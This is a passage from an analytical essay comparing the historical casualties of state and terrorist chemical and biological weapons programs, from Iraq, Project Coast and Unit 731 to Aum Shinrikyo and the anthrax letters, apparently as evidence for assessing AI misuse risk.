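Saddam wanted chemical weapons for the war he had started in 1980 with Iran, which had about three times Iraq's population. Iraq later told the United Nations that it had produced roughly 3,850 tonnes of chemical agents, chiefly mustard gas and nerve agents. Its forces used them against Iranian troops from 1983 until the war ended in 1988. The fullest investigation of the Iraqi programs is the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), usually called the Duelfer report after Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group. The group interviewed Saddam's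 ministers and generals in captivity. It reports in its key findings that Saddam believed chemical weapons had halted Iranian ground offensives and helped to save his government.

The CIA estimated in 1991 that chemical weapons had caused more than 50,000 Iranian casualties, and Iranian figures are higher. Most of these people survived, many with permanent damage to their lungs or eyes. Commonly quoted death tolls range from about 5,000 to 20,000, and the lower ones tend to leave out people who died of their injuries years later.

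Saddam's forces also used chemical weapons on Iraq's own Kurdish citizens. In March 1988 Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters took Halabja, a Kurdish town near the border, and on 16 March Iraqi aircraft dropped chemical weapons on it. Estimates of the dead mostly fall between 3,200, the number of names on a list of victims, and 5,000, the figure Kurdish officials generally use. Thousands more were injured. It remains the deadliest chemical attack on a civilian population. The air force and army also used chemical weapons on dozens of Kurdish villages as part of a campaign known as the Anfal. Human Rights Watch estimated that the Anfal killed between 50,000 and 100,000 people, but soldiers shot most of them, and those deaths shouldn't be counted as chemical weapons deaths. Ali Hasan al-Majid, the cousin of Saddam who directed the campaign, denied any part in the chemical attacks when Americans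 interrogated him. An Iraqi court later convicted him over Halabja, and the government executed him in 2010.

Iraq's biological program began inside its intelligence service in the early 1970s and became a serious weapons effort only in the 1980s. Righetti cites an estimate that it cost about $80 million. Iraq declared that it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, although the Iraq Survey Group considers the number of bombs uncertain.

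Just before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam authorised biological attacks on Israel, Saudi Arabia and US forces, and he wanted every Israeli city hit. The Duelfer report's volume on *Biological Warfare* opens with his demand that month for "these germs to be fixed on the missiles". He did not specify what would trigger the order, but the Iraq Survey Group thought it would have been a threat to the leadership itself or the use of unconventional weapons by the United States. Saddam judged that neither had happened, and Iraq did not fire the biological missiles. Weapons experts have since doubted that the munitions would have spread disease very effectively, so the threat was real but the harm would probably have been smaller than Saddam supposed.

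A secret team of scientists under Iraq's intelligence service, separate from the military program, killed a small number of people by testing poisons and toxins on them. The Iraq Survey Group believed the aim was to find ways to kill or disable the government's opponents. The experiments seem to have continued until the mid-1990s, in laboratories that Iraq never declared and UN inspectors did not know about.

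Iraq's defeat in 1991 stopped both programs from going further. Bombing crippled the chemical industry, and the ceasefire required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons under the supervision of UN inspectors (UNSCOM), with sanctions in place until it complied. After using chemical weapons for five years, Iraq could hardly deny having them. It admitted to them, and inspectors destroyed hundreds of tonnes of agent. Its leaders decided to conceal the biological program. They ordered staff to destroy the weapons and clean up the sites, and presented Al Hakam, the main production plant, as a pesticide and animal feed factory. The government greatly expanded the plant between 1992 and 1994, while the inspections were under way.

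UNSCOM uncovered the deception largely through paperwork. Inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have needed, and nobody could account for the rest. In July 1995 the government admitted producing biological agents. A month later Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons industries, fled to Jordan, and officials in Baghdad then conceded that they had also filled weapons with the agents. UN inspectors destroyed Al Hakam in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its biological program after that, or that Saddam had discussed doing so.

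The United States and Britain justified the 2003 invasion chiefly by saying that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was making more. The search afterwards found only a few old, abandoned chemical munitions. Two captured trailers, which some officials had taken for mobile biological factories, almost certainly made hydrogen. According to the Congressional Research Service's (2004) summary of the Duelfer report, prewar US assessments of Iraq's capabilities were mostly wrong, although analysts had probably read Saddam's intentions correctly. He hoped to rebuild his weapons programs once sanctions ended. His priorities were missiles, battlefield chemical weapons and a nuclear capability, with biological weapons well down the list.

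Iraq's own conduct helps to explain the mistake. It had destroyed its undeclared weapons in secret, so it had no good way of proving that they were gone, and UNSCOM could not verify their destruction in seven years of inspections. Until the invasion, Iraqi officials also kept giving the UN a false account of what had happened to the stocks of biological agent. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told the US Senate he believed there were no hidden stocks, but could not rule out that Iraq had moved some material abroad before the war.

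### South Africa's Project Coast

South Africa's Project Coast began in 1981 and officially ended in 1995. The country had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, so the program's offensive biological work violated the treaty from the start. The standard account is *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002). Gould and Folb had investigated the program for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined the crimes of the apartheid years.

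The government of the time believed it faced a "total onslaught" directed from Moscow, and saw the movements for majority rule as part of it. Constand Viljoen, who headed the defence force when Coast began, told Gould and Folb that the military had wanted a way to control crowds without live ammunition, because the police had caused international outrage by shooting school pupils in Soweto in 1976. Gould and Folb point out that the police had tear gas that year and fired bullets anyway, which weakens his explanation. They accept that protecting troops against chemical attack was one aim, but conclude that the main motive was to deal with political opposition at home.

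Wouter Basson, an army doctor in his early thirties, ran the program through front companies. Delta G Scientific handled chemicals, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories tested them on animals and did most of the biological work. The enterprise was small. Delta G had about 200 employees around 1990, including cleaners and clerks, and Roodeplaat had 31 technical professionals, 11 of them with university degrees. A forensic auditor put the cost of Delta G at 127 million rand, including 37 million spent on selling the company to private owners. Some employees did not know whom they worked for. One Delta G chemist thought Basson was a client and reported to him on her AIDS research every four months.

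Delta G made tear gas in large amounts. In 1989 the project produced 20 tonnes of an especially strong type called CR, and the army loaded half of it into munitions. The police then used CR on demonstrators without telling anyone that they had changed gases, even when a health professional asked. Delta G also made about a tonne each of MDMA (ecstasy) and methaqualone, a sedative sold on the street in South Africa as Mandrax. The official reason for making the drugs was crowd control, but Gould and Folb don't believe it and could not establish the real purpose.

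Scientists at Roodeplaat looked for poisons that a post-mortem would not reveal. They told investigators they had expected the security forces to use the poisons for assassinations, and in 1989 the head of research gave police and army contacts a list of what was available. Gould and Folb found no evidence that either company stockpiled lethal agents in quantity. Roodeplaat did hold organisms that could have caused an epidemic, so Coast was more dangerous than its size suggests, though far less dangerous than Biopreparat.

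The fertility research has attracted the most myths. Roodeplaat's first managing director, Daniel Goosen, testified that he and Basson had discussed a contraceptive vaccine that the government could give to black women without their knowledge. Another director, Schalk van Rensburg, confirmed this aim, although Basson had initially told him that the vaccine was for female soldiers of an allied army in Angola. Fertility studies made up 18% of Roodeplaat's projects, and the scientist who led them denies knowing of any such purpose. The laboratory never produced a usable vaccine of any kind, although newspapers reported in 1998 that it had produced one that worked only on black women.

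### Victims and suspects in South Africa

Nobody has a reliable count of Coast's victims. Gould and Folb list dozens of alleged poisonings between 1981 and 1993, but many rest on the word of one self-confessed killer, and the poison did not always come from Coast. The case of Siphiwo Mtimkulu, a young activist, shows why the victims are hard to count. Doctors found in 1981 that he had been poisoned with thallium, a toxic metal, around the time of his release from police detention. He sued the police and then disappeared. Clarke (2026), in *Dr Wouter Basson, please tell us who poisoned Siphiwo Mtimkulu*, was still asking who had poisoned him. Coast only began in 1981, so its scientists may have had nothing to do with the poisoning.

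The link is stronger in the case of Frank Chikane, a church leader who survived an attempt on his life in April 1989, when someone poisoned his clothes. The head of research at Roodeplaat testified that he had given policemen a poison and explained how to put it on clothing, but Gould and Folb could not confirm that it was the same substance. The security forces also killed some of their own men whom they considered a risk to secrecy.

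A few incidents targeted groups rather than individuals. According to one Roodeplaat microbiologist, the security forces put salmonella in the sugar at an African National Congress meeting, and someone later told him that all the delegates had fallen ill. In 1989 members of a covert army unit allegedly received cholera bacteria to contaminate the water of a camp in Namibia and disrupt the country's first free elections. Gould and Folb record no casualties from this attempt.

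Daily Maverick (2026) recounts the gravest allegation, that Basson helped to murder captured fighters from SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement. The killers sedated the men or gave them lethal injections, and dropped the bodies from a plane into the Atlantic. Johan Theron, a member of the special forces, testified that he had carried out such killings. In one of them, in 1983, he and a doctor first tried an experimental substance on three men, and injected them when it failed. The judge at Basson's trial believed Theron's account of his own part in murder but rejected his evidence against Basson. The killings are therefore much better established than any role Basson had in them.

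Poor management considerably limited what Coast achieved. The committee of generals overseeing the project approved budgets for work that its members did not understand, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found the military command grossly negligent. Basson could bypass his nominal superior, the surgeon-general, and deal directly with the head of the special forces. With so little supervision, some participants used the project to get rich. Philip Mijburgh, a director of Delta G, made about 15 million rand when the state sold the company. Some of the scientists also held back, and told Gould and Folb that they would not have given the military certain results for use in weapons.

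South Africa's transition to democracy ended the program before anyone outside knew much about it. F.W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered Coast in March 1991 to make no lethal chemical agents. James (2026), in *De Klerk shocked when Project Coast revealed as apartheid biological weapons programme*, describes how de Klerk was dismayed by what he learned and suspended those involved. In January 1993, nine days after South Africa signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, officers supposedly dumped the remaining drugs and chemicals at sea. Investigators later doubted this because nobody had properly checked what was in the drums.

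Project Coast was fully exposed by accident. In January 1997 the narcotics police arrested Basson on suspicion of selling ecstasy, and soon afterwards investigators found four trunks of Coast documents at the home of an associate. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the scientists to public hearings in June and July 1998. Nelson Mandela's government, which had no part in the program, tried to have the hearings closed to the public because officials feared that testimony would embarrass foreign governments and teach others how to make the weapons. The commission held the hearings in public but kept the technical documents out of the record.

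Basson's criminal trial lasted from October 1999 to April 2002. He faced 67 charges, including murder, conspiracy, drug offences and fraud. Judge Willie Hartzenberg acquitted him of all the charges that remained at the end of the trial. The judge accepted, for instance, that Basson had been selling rifles on the day of his arrest and didn't know about the ecstasy. During the trial, the lead prosecutor accused the judge of bias and unsuccessfully asked him to step down. James (2026), in *How Mbeki’s NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable*, blames the outcome on legal missteps, political caution and the difficulty of the evidence.

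Basson also still faces disciplinary proceedings as a doctor. In December 2013 a committee of the Health Professions Council found him guilty of unprofessional conduct. According to Daily Maverick (2016), it found that he had coordinated the large-scale production of illegal drugs, armed mortars with tear gas, supplied substances to disorient kidnap victims, and made suicide capsules for soldiers. Basson replied that he had acted as a soldier under orders. He then had the proceedings halted because two committee members belonged to medical associations that had campaigned against him. When the council scheduled a new hearing for 2024, he asked the High Court to stop the case permanently, arguing that the events had happened some 40 years earlier. The court refused in 2026 (Venter, *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson’s request to halt disciplinary proceedings*). Basson, then 75, was still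 practising as a cardiologist in Cape Town.

Coast's know-how also outlasted the project. Its managers had the research copied onto optical disks. Thirteen of these went into a safe that could be opened only when the president, the surgeon-general and Basson's successor were all present. Gould and Folb could not find out what was on the disks, how many copies existed, or how many scientists had kept their own reports, though several admitted they had.

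### What the programs share, and where they differ

The Soviet biological program came to light through an accident and two defectors, and the South African one through a drugs arrest. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's, but their powers came from the UN Security Council after Iraq's military defeat, not from a treaty. Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the ceasefire obliged it to. Foreign intelligence services underestimated the Soviet program tenfold, and in 2003 they described an Iraqi arsenal that had not existed for twelve years. Given that record, claims today that a government has a secret program, or that it has none, deserve some caution.

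All three governments also developed poisons for murdering individuals, the Soviet Union through a secret police laboratory. Such murders fall far below the thresholds of thousands or millions of deaths used in models of AI misuse, but they account for most of the deliberate killing that anyone has traced to toxins or germs in these three countries. The mass killing involved chemical weapons, and Iraq did nearly all of it. The worst biological disaster of the three programs, at Sverdlovsk, was a peacetime accident.

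State programs varied so much in size that they make an awkward reference class. Biopreparat had perhaps a thousand times as many staff as Roodeplaat had technical professionals. In headcount and budget, Project Coast was closer to a large non-state group than to the Soviet effort. It differed from such a group in having the protection of a state. Police and soldiers wanted its products, prisoners were available to test them on, and generals approved its spending without asking what the money was for.

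## What have terrorists and lone actors achieved with the same weapons?

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about twice as much on weapons of mass destruction as South Africa is thought to have spent on its biological program. It had trained scientists, its own buildings and about five years to work. As far as anyone knows, its germs and toxins harmed nobody, while its nerve agents killed 23 people.

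Most other non-state attackers have achieved less. The table covers the main cases and leaves out hoaxes and plots that the police stopped.

| Attack or effort | Responsible | Dead | Injured or ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in restaurants, Oregon, 1984 | Rajneeshee commune | 0 | 751 |
| Biological attacks in Japan, 1990–1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 0 | None known |
| Sarin in Matsumoto, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | 8 | About 200 |
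| Sarin in Tokyo, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 14 | 6,252 by one count |
| Biological work in Afghanistan, 1999–2001 | Al-Qaeda | 0 | 0 |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Bruce Ivins, according to the FBI | 5 | 17 |
| Chlorine and mustard gas, Iraq and Syria, 2014–2017 | Islamic State | No reliable total | Hundreds at least |

Older accounts give lower death tolls for the sarin attacks, partly because two of the injured died many years later. The number of injured in Tokyo overstates the harm, because thousands of people went to hospital but probably only a few hundred were seriously hurt. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts the severely injured at 50.

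### Why Aum failed with germs and half succeeded with chemicals

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga school run by Shoko Asahara, who later preached that the world was about to end. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Asahara then decided to hasten the apocalypse. By 1995 he had about 10,000 followers in Japan.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the cult's weapons work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had asked these men little about the biological program because it had produced no casualties.

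The cult tried botulinum toxin first and anthrax later. In 1990 its members drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying what they believed was toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody noticed the attacks. One member fell into a vat of the liquid and nearly drowned, but did not get sick. In 1993 the cult sprayed what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack two years later.

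Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had harmful organisms. He also calls the failure "over determined" in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, because several other weaknesses would probably have stopped the cult even if it had obtained them.

One of those weaknesses was a lack of tacit knowledge. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied for a doctorate in virology but had little practice with the bacteria he was trying to grow. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that this work takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. That partly explains the difference between Aum's two programs, because its chemists were working in the field they had studied.

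Secrecy made the shortage of skills worse. About a dozen members of the inner circle planned and carried out the attacks, and even drove the trucks. Ordinary followers staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for. The cult could not advertise for a bacteriologist, and it avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace a purchase to it. Its leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he chose between projects with poor information about all of them.

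Secrecy and poor oversight hampered the Soviet and South African programs too, but only Aum had to worry about the police. The Japanese police were very slow to act, but when they arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume the biological work until 1992.

The chemical program was a partial success at best. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult put about 100 members and $30 million into a large plant that never produced any sarin. The sarin it used came from smaller-scale production. In June 1994 members released some in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, to try to kill judges hearing a land case against the cult. The police suspected a local man for months. Japanese courts also found that members killed a man with VX, another nerve agent, in December 1994.

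The Tokyo attack was rushed. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of a nerve agent near the cult's main compound, and its leaders destroyed most of what they had. In March, expecting a raid within days, they had a new batch made quickly and released it on five subway trains, hoping to distract the police. A release like the one the cult originally planned could have killed hundreds of people, potentially thousands, according to Transformer.

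Analysts disagree about what Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological weapons program shows. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, saw the failure of such a rich and determined group as a sign of how hard it is to kill many people with disease. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* argues that writers spread misinformation about the cult's work with germs, and that American officials drew the wrong conclusion from a total failure. Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded that the United States had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

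Danzig is less reassured. He stresses that Aum kept returning to these weapons after every setback, and Bleek adds that another group might be less inept. Both are right that Aum made avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong specialist, and an AI system might now help to fill that gap in expertise. A group's secrecy and fear of the police are harder to avoid. Danzig and colleagues also judged that government backing would greatly improve a terrorist group's chances.

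### The Rajneeshee poisonings

The biological attack with the most victims in US history had a much smaller aim, which was to win control of a county government. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had built a commune in rural Oregon, and some of their leaders planned to make other voters too ill to go to the polls. They tested the idea in autumn 1984 by putting salmonella in salad bars and other restaurant food in the town of The Dalles. The test made 751 people ill, and 45 of them went to hospital. None died, and the commune dropped the plan before the election.

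The poisoners had less money than Aum and far less scientific ambition. They had a legitimate clinic with a laboratory and a nurse in charge, so they didn't need to hide the ordinary part of the work. They could use a common germ because they wanted to make people sick rather than kill them, so their success is weak evidence of anyone's ability to kill thousands.

The case does show that a deliberate outbreak can be mistaken for an accident. Public health officials first attributed this one to restaurant workers with poor hygiene. A year later, Rajneesh fell out with his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and publicly accused her of the poisonings. Investigators then found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. If the two had not fallen out, the medical literature might still describe the outbreak as an accident.

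### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's chief lieutenant, wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning that they were easy to make. Al-Zawahiri believed these warnings, whereas Asahara had come to suspect that they were a trick.

He first recruited a Pakistani government microbiologist, who travelled to Europe looking for material and contacts but fell out with al-Qaeda over money. The group then turned to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from a California university, who spent several months in 2001 trying to set up an anthrax laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion ended the work that autumn. Investigators found no sign that Sufaat had obtained a dangerous strain, although a US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the program had been further along than intelligence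 agencies had believed. The program lasted only about two years, too short a time to know whether it would have failed as Aum's did.

In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of bombs designed to spread chlorine. The attacks were more effective at frightening people than at poisoning them. The CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Peter Bergen, who reported it in CTC Sentinel, that the explosions were killing people but the chlorine was not.

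Of these groups, Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, came closest to being a state. It had some 30,000 fighters, and at its height it taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but at lower concentrations than First World War armies had managed. In March 2016 its fighters fired mustard at the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu, killing a three-year-old girl, and hundreds of people sought treatment. Jean Pascal Zanders had predicted roughly this in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, written in the late 1990s. He thought terrorists could get such weapons, but of much poorer quality than those in military arsenals.

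Islamic State's record doesn't show what a group could do without military pressure, because it was fighting a war on several fronts while the United States targeted its chemists from the air. It also had help from a former state program. Abu Malik, one of its chemical weapons engineers, had worked at Saddam Hussein's main production site before joining al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005. An American air strike killed him in January 2015, before most of the mustard attacks.

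### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two US senators. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America", and many officials suspected al-Qaeda. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

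The scientific evidence in that case was weaker than the FBI had suggested. Investigators had found the same rare mutations in anthrax from the letters and from a flask that Ivins kept. The FBI asked the National Academies to review the science, and their committee reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but that science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The committee also found no sound basis for estimating how much time or skill the sender had needed. It did not examine the other evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

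These doubts are more about the man and the flask than about where the anthrax came from in general. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which the Army had obtained in 1981 and shared with a limited number of laboratories for research. Whoever sent the letters very probably had some connection to that research, directly or through someone else.

If the FBI was right, the attack fits two reference classes. Ivins acted alone and against his employer's wishes, but a government had trained him, paid for his laboratory and supplied the organism. Righetti's model would group him with other people who have doctorates in laboratory biology, though very few of them have access to anthrax. His employer's work was defensive and legal, so it was not a state program in the sense used here either.

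It is probably best to consider the decision to attack separately from the means. The letters are evidence that a trained individual may decide to attack, which supports keeping lone actors in a threat model, but they are poor evidence that such a person could do it from a garage. They also point to a danger that is easily left out of either kind of model, an insider in a legitimate government laboratory.

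### Counts of attempts

The best-known survey of earlier cases is *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2001), in which Seth Carus of the National Defense University looked for illicit uses of biological agents in the twentieth century. He found about 180 cases, roughly three-quarters of which were threats or hoaxes. Someone used an agent in only about 20 cases, and most of the perpetrators were criminals with private motives, such as murdering a relative, rather than terrorists.

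Later researchers have used databases of terrorist incidents. Tin and colleagues (2022) found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, which killed 9 people and injured 806. The Oregon poisonings account for about nine-tenths of the injuries and the anthrax letters for more than half of the deaths. Chemical attacks have been more common and deadlier. DeLuca and colleagues (2021) counted 347 between 1970 and 2017, which killed 921 people, an average of fewer than three per attack. The total probably includes people killed by the blast of a chlorine bomb rather than by the gas.

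The University of Maryland's POICN database, which also includes plots and attempts to acquire a weapon, lists roughly 500 incidents since 1990 involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, most of them chemical. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The totals differ mainly because researchers differ on whether to count hoaxes, toxins, private murders and unfinished plots.

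None of these counts gives a reliable success rate. Aum's first biological attacks went unnoticed for years, so other failures may be missing from the databases, and a successful poisoning can pass for a natural outbreak, as the one in Oregon did. The small number of deaths is more certain, because a terrorist attack that killed thousands of people with chemical or biological weapons would be hard to overlook, and nobody has found one.

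Lack of skill only partly explains why biological attacks are rare. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of the recipients attack anyone. People who do want to kill strangers usually have easier means. CTC Sentinel points out that a gunman with no terrorist training killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did. The preference for easier means could change if biological weapons became much easier to make, so it is weaker evidence about the future than about the past.

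Recent plots follow the older pattern, and most have involved ricin, which is very hard to turn into a weapon that kills many people. An Islamic State supporter tried to make it in Cologne in 2018. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor linked to the group's Afghan branch who was carrying castor bean mash, the raw material for ricin. Neither man used a ricin weapon. In a study published in July 2026, former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told a Cambridge researcher that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not to work on weapons of mass destruction.

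In January 2025 Axel Rudakubana pleaded guilty in an English court to producing ricin and to murdering three girls at a dance class in Southport the previous July. He had killed the girls with a knife, and police found the ricin at his home after the attack.

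## Have states really done more harm than terrorists?

States have killed far more people with chemical weapons than terrorists have. For biological weapons, the answer depends mostly on the program Japan ran in occupied China until 1945. Since then governments have killed few people with disease, as far as anyone knows, and the largest group of confirmed victims died because of an accident.

### A century of biological programs

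The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa were not the only states with biological weapons programs. In *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, Carus (2017) reviewed the public evidence on 44 countries suspected of having one. He concluded that 23 had a program, or probably or possibly had one, and that three considered starting one but decided against it. The other 18, about two in five of the suspected countries, never had a program. The number of active programs ranged from none in 1920 to perhaps eight in 1990.

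Most of the programs on Carus's list were small and brief, closer to South Africa's than to the Soviet Union's, and aimed at sabotage, assassination or limited battlefield use. Only the United States and the Soviet Union learned to spread disease over areas large enough to cause mass casualties. In slides from a 2018 talk, published by UNODA, Carus adds that many small programs came to light only after they had ended, and that no public report describes a large one today.

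### Japan's Unit 731

Japan is the exception in actual killing. Ishii Shiro, an army doctor, built a network of secret laboratories around Unit 731, whose main site was at Pingfan in north-eastern China. The network had 10,045 staff by the end of 1939 (Tsuneishi 2005, *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*). Its doctors infected prisoners, most of them Chinese, to see how they died. Surviving records document 850 deaths up to July 1943, and specialists widely accept a total of 3,000 at Pingfan by the end of the war. Pilch and Pomper put the deaths from experiments above 10,000.

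Historians disagree much more about the attacks on Chinese towns and troops. In October 1940 Japanese aircraft spread plague in the city of Ningbo and killed 106 people, whom two local researchers later identified by name. That was the deadliest of the early attacks on cities, but Tsuneishi considers it a military failure, given the risk to the bombers. The Chinese authorities learned from it, and an attack on Changde a year later killed or sickened fewer than ten people. In the Zhejiang campaign of 1942 cholera killed more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers, according to a captured Japanese medic who suspected that the army had understated the figure. Ishii had already told a superior that starting an epidemic on purpose was harder than he had once thought.

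Nobody has a comparable count of the Chinese dead. Frischknecht, in *The History of Biological Warfare*, estimates that biological warfare killed several tens of thousands of people in the twentieth century, mainly in these attacks. Pilch and Pomper allow for several hundred thousand. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, published even higher figures from a writer who has a book on the unit, including 210,000 cholera deaths in Yunnan province and 200,000 in Shandong.

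The highest totals come from attributing whole wartime epidemics to the attacks, although refugees and armies also spread cholera. These totals are also hard to reconcile with Ishii's own complaints. But Japan burned its records, and people far from any doctor would have died uncounted. A toll of tens of thousands seems plausible, but only a few thousand deaths are well documented.

### Rhodesia and Syria

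Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows that a government can use chemical and biological weapons with few resources. Between 1975 and 1980, while its white minority government was losing a war against black nationalist guerrillas, a small team based at a university medical school supplied poisons to its security forces. The forces put the poisons, mostly insecticide and rat poison, in clothing, food and drink, and put cholera into water.

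Reviewers of Glenn Cross's *Dirty War*, the main history, report different death tolls. Carus (2018), in *Book Review*, reports that Cross is most comfortable with 1,500 to 2,500 deaths, while Shaffer (2018), in a review also titled *Dirty War*, reports hundreds. Neither figure includes civilians. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes one place near the Mozambique border where 200 civilians died after its only water supply was poisoned. Even on the low estimate, this handful of people with farm chemicals killed more people than Biopreparat is known to have.

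Whether Rhodesia's anthrax epidemic was deliberate is harder to settle. The epidemic began in 1978 and caused 10,738 recorded human cases and 200 deaths. *Reanalysis of the anthrax epidemic in Rhodesia, 1978–1984* (Wilson, Brediger and colleagues, 2016) raises the number of cases to 17,199. Meryl Nass, an American doctor, argued in 1992 that somebody had started the epidemic deliberately. The disease jumped between distant districts, devastated black farmers' cattle and barely touched white-owned ranches. A senior Rhodesian officer later said that the Special Air Service, an elite army unit, had the task of spreading anthrax from aircraft.

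Turner (2025) weighs this evidence in *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic* and, like Cross, concludes that the outbreak was most likely natural. Anthrax was already present in the region, and the war had wrecked the veterinary service in the areas where black farmers lived. This explanation is more persuasive, but the question matters because counting the epidemic as an attack would roughly quadruple the documented deaths from state biological weapons since 1945.

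Syria's government used chemical weapons repeatedly in the civil war that began in 2011. In the worst attack, in August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, an area of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. French intelligence counted at least 281 dead in videos of the attack, and the US government put the toll at 1,429. UN inspectors confirmed that sarin was used but had no mandate to say who fired it. Most outside investigators hold the government responsible, though Syria and Russia blamed the rebels. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the attacks continued, mostly with chlorine.

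The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* finds strong evidence that Egypt used phosgene and mustard gas in Yemen between 1963 and 1967, a case that has attracted less notice.

### The two records side by side

| Who | Deaths from biological weapons | Deaths from chemical weapons | Threatened but not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1932–1945 | 3,000 to over 10,000 in experiments; about 1,800 to several hundred thousand in attacks | Used in China; toll uncertain | Plague bombs, ready by the end of 1944 |
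| Soviet Union | At least 66 in one accident; 3 more disputed | Individual murders | Biological attacks with mass casualties |
| Iraq | A small number of prisoners | 5,000 to 20,000 Iranians; 3,200 to 5,000 at Halabja | Biological bombs and missile warheads |
| Rhodesia | Unknown | Hundreds to 2,500, plus civilians | Little beyond what it used |
| South Africa | No reliable count | No reliable count | Organisms that could have started an epidemic |
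| Syria | None known | About 300 to 1,400 at Ghouta; more elsewhere | About 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 0 | 23 | A much larger sarin attack |
| Sender of the anthrax letters | 5 | 0 | Nothing known |
| All terrorists in the Global Terrorism Database | 9 (1970–2019) | 921 (1970–2017) | No known capacity for biological mass casualties |

States have killed far more people with chemical weapons than terrorists have. Iraq and Syria alone killed at least 8,500 people on the lowest estimates, about nine times the terrorist total. Using the highest estimates and adding Rhodesia raises the ratio to about thirty. Including the First World War, in which gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, would widen the gap further.

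The biological column is just as lopsided, but only because it includes Japan. Without Japan, states account for 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk, three disputed deaths at Aralsk, and small or unknown numbers in Iraq, Rhodesia and South Africa, compared with nine deaths for terrorists. States have therefore probably caused more biological harm than terrorists since 1945, but the record is thin. The case that they have threatened more harm is much stronger, because no terrorist group has come near the capacity of the Soviet or American program.

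### Harm for each year of effort

Governments have also spent far more time on these weapons than terrorists have, so a fairer comparison divides harm by effort. The natural unit of effort is a program-year (one year of one program) for states and an attempt for terrorists.

Six biological weapons programs have reasonably firm dates. The University of Bradford's *Background Brief 1* dates Iraq's from 1974 or 1975 to 1991 and South Africa's from 1981 to 1995, or about 16 and 14 years. Rhodesia's program lasted 5 years, Japan's 13, the United States' 26 (1943 to 1969) and the Soviet Union's 64, if it ran from 1928 to 1992. The total is 138 program-years.

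The next step is to count harmful events. An event here is an episode of any length in which a program's germs or toxins killed or sickened people outside it. The six programs produced nine:

- Japan's experiments on prisoners, and its attacks on Ningbo, Changde and Zhejiang
- the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk
- Iraq's tests on prisoners
- Rhodesia's use of cholera
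- the salmonella at a meeting of South Africa's African National Congress

Some of these rest on disputed or second-hand evidence, so nine is a generous count. Nine events works out to one every 15 program-years. Carus's slides list four past examples of terrorists: the Rajneeshees, Aum, al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters. Two of them harmed somebody.

The state figure changes with the cases one admits:

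- Without Japan and Rhodesia, which used germs in war, it is 4 events in 120 program-years, or one every 30 years.
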